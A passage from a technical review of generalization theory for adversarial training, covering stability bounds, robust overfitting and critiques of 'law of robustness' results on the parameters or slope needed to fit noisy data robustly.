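2. Otherwise both runs use the same example. Without an attack, such a step never increases their distance. With one, each run has its own worst input, and the two inputs can be $2\epsilon$ apart, so the distance may grow by $2\alpha K\epsilon$.

Adding up the steps and multiplying by the slope bounds the expected robust gap by

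$$2\alpha TL\Big(\frac Ln+K\epsilon\Big).$$

The second term does not shrink as $n$ grows. It arises because the robust loss has kinks where the worst input jumps, even if the ordinary loss has none.

*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022), also led by Jiancong Xiao, derives bounds of this type in which the radius term grows at a rate between $\epsilon\sqrt T$ and $\epsilon T$. The lower rate is attainable for convex losses and small steps. Gradients of a convex function never push two points directly apart, so in step 2 the squared distance grows by at most $\alpha^2$ times the squared difference of the gradients. If $\alpha$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt T$, the part of the distance that does not depend on $n$ is of order $\alpha K\epsilon\sqrt T$.

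In *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (2021), Xing, Song and Cheng also attribute the worse stability of adversarial training to the kinks. They prove upper and lower bounds on stability and propose adding noise during training so that the weights avoid the kinks. Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024) extend the approach to wide two-layer networks with smooth activations, without assumptions on the data, and use early stopping to control the bound. Stability bounds grow with training time, which is consistent with robust overfitting. An ARC bound for a fixed class cannot capture this dependence on training time because it is the same after every step.

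A lower bound on stability does not imply a lower bound on the gap. For example, take linear functions with loss $\phi(t)=-t$, an attack with $p=\infty$, and a sample whose inputs are all 0. Training from zero weights leaves them at zero. Suppose we replace one input with a vector whose entries all equal a tiny number $\tau$. Once training draws that example, the penalty $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ makes every weight alternate between roughly 0 and $-\alpha\epsilon$. At every second step, the two runs' robust losses at the origin differ by about $\alpha\epsilon^2d$, however large $n$ is and however small $\tau$ is. But under this loss the robust gap equals the ordinary gap, which vanishes for such data as $\tau$ goes to 0.

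### Complexity and the smallest slope that fits

Another line of work asks how steep a function must be to fit its training data at all, since a small slope guarantees robustness. Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, connect this to standard Rademacher complexity. Their inputs lie on the unit sphere and the labels are independent of them. Let $G$ be the largest complexity that the class can reach on $n/2$ inputs of norm 1. With high probability, every function in the class with values in $[-1,1]$ and a mean squared training error below about 0.26 has slope at least

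$$\frac{0.007}G.$$

For two-layer networks with $k$ neurons and bounded weights, $G$ is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, so the bound grows like $\sqrt{n/k}$. Husain and Balle conclude that a bounded slope requires about as many neurons as data points in these networks, and about $\log n$ layers in deeper ones.

The theorem is correct but adds little for classes that can fit the data. A function that fits this well has an average $yf(x)$ of at least 0.49 over the sample. By the swapping argument, the largest such average in the class has expected value at most $G$, and it rarely exceeds $G$ by much. If $G$ is well below 0.49, then with high probability no function in the class fits, and the theorem is vacuous. If $G$ is about 0.49 or more, the theorem guarantees a slope of at most about 0.015. This is weaker than the slope of at least 0.49 that fitting the labels already forces, because the outputs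 must differ by 0.98 between some pair of points no more than 2 apart. The growth with $\sqrt n$ therefore applies only to classes without a fitting network.

Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under a condition on the input distribution, a model needs on the order of $nd$ parameters to fit noisy data with a bounded slope. This law of robustness gives about 150 million parameters for CIFAR-10 if constants are ignored. They called the relation between the law and robust generalization an open problem, which More, Das and colleagues (2026) study in *Does Order Matter* for squared losses and Euclidean attacks. Their work is purely theoretical.

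They begin with a lower bound on the gap of an individual predictor, which no lower bound on ARC provides. Let $\nu^2$ be the part of the squared loss that comes from label noise and that no predictor can avoid. If a predictor of slope $L$ has an ordinary training loss of $\nu^2-\kappa$, its robust gap is at least

$$\nu^2-\big(\sqrt{\nu^2-\kappa}+L\epsilon\big)^2.$$

The robust test loss cannot fall below $\nu^2$, and the slope limits how much an attack can add to the training loss. Together, these bounds guarantee a gap of $\kappa$ when there is no attack, and the guarantee weakens as the radius grows. The inequality therefore describes the gap that comes from fitting noise, and it gives no reason to expect robust gaps to be larger than ordinary ones.

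More and colleagues also compare the two complexities for the class of all functions with values in $[-1,1]$ and slope at most $L$. The highest and lowest values of such a function within a ball around $x$ are also functions of $x$ with slope at most $L$, so the robust squared losses have at most twice the complexity of the ordinary ones. An adversary can raise the complexity from 0 to its maximum for a hand-picked family of dips, but not for the full Lipschitz class.

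They conclude from these pieces that a predictor which fits below the noise level needs a slope of order $n^{1/d}$, as in earlier work without an adversary. When they restrict the class to functions with small robust loss, their lower bound on the slope also depends on the radius and on a sampling term of order at most $1/\sqrt n$. They interpret this as a change in the order of the law. But any predictor that meets their conditions at a positive radius also meets them at radius 0, so the larger bound at radius 0 applies to it too. The dependence on the radius therefore comes from looseness in the proof, not from a property of robust predictors. For $d\ge3$, the sampling term is at most of the same order as other terms in the bound.

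For images, the rate itself has no practical significance. With $n=50{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004, and doubling that value would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images.
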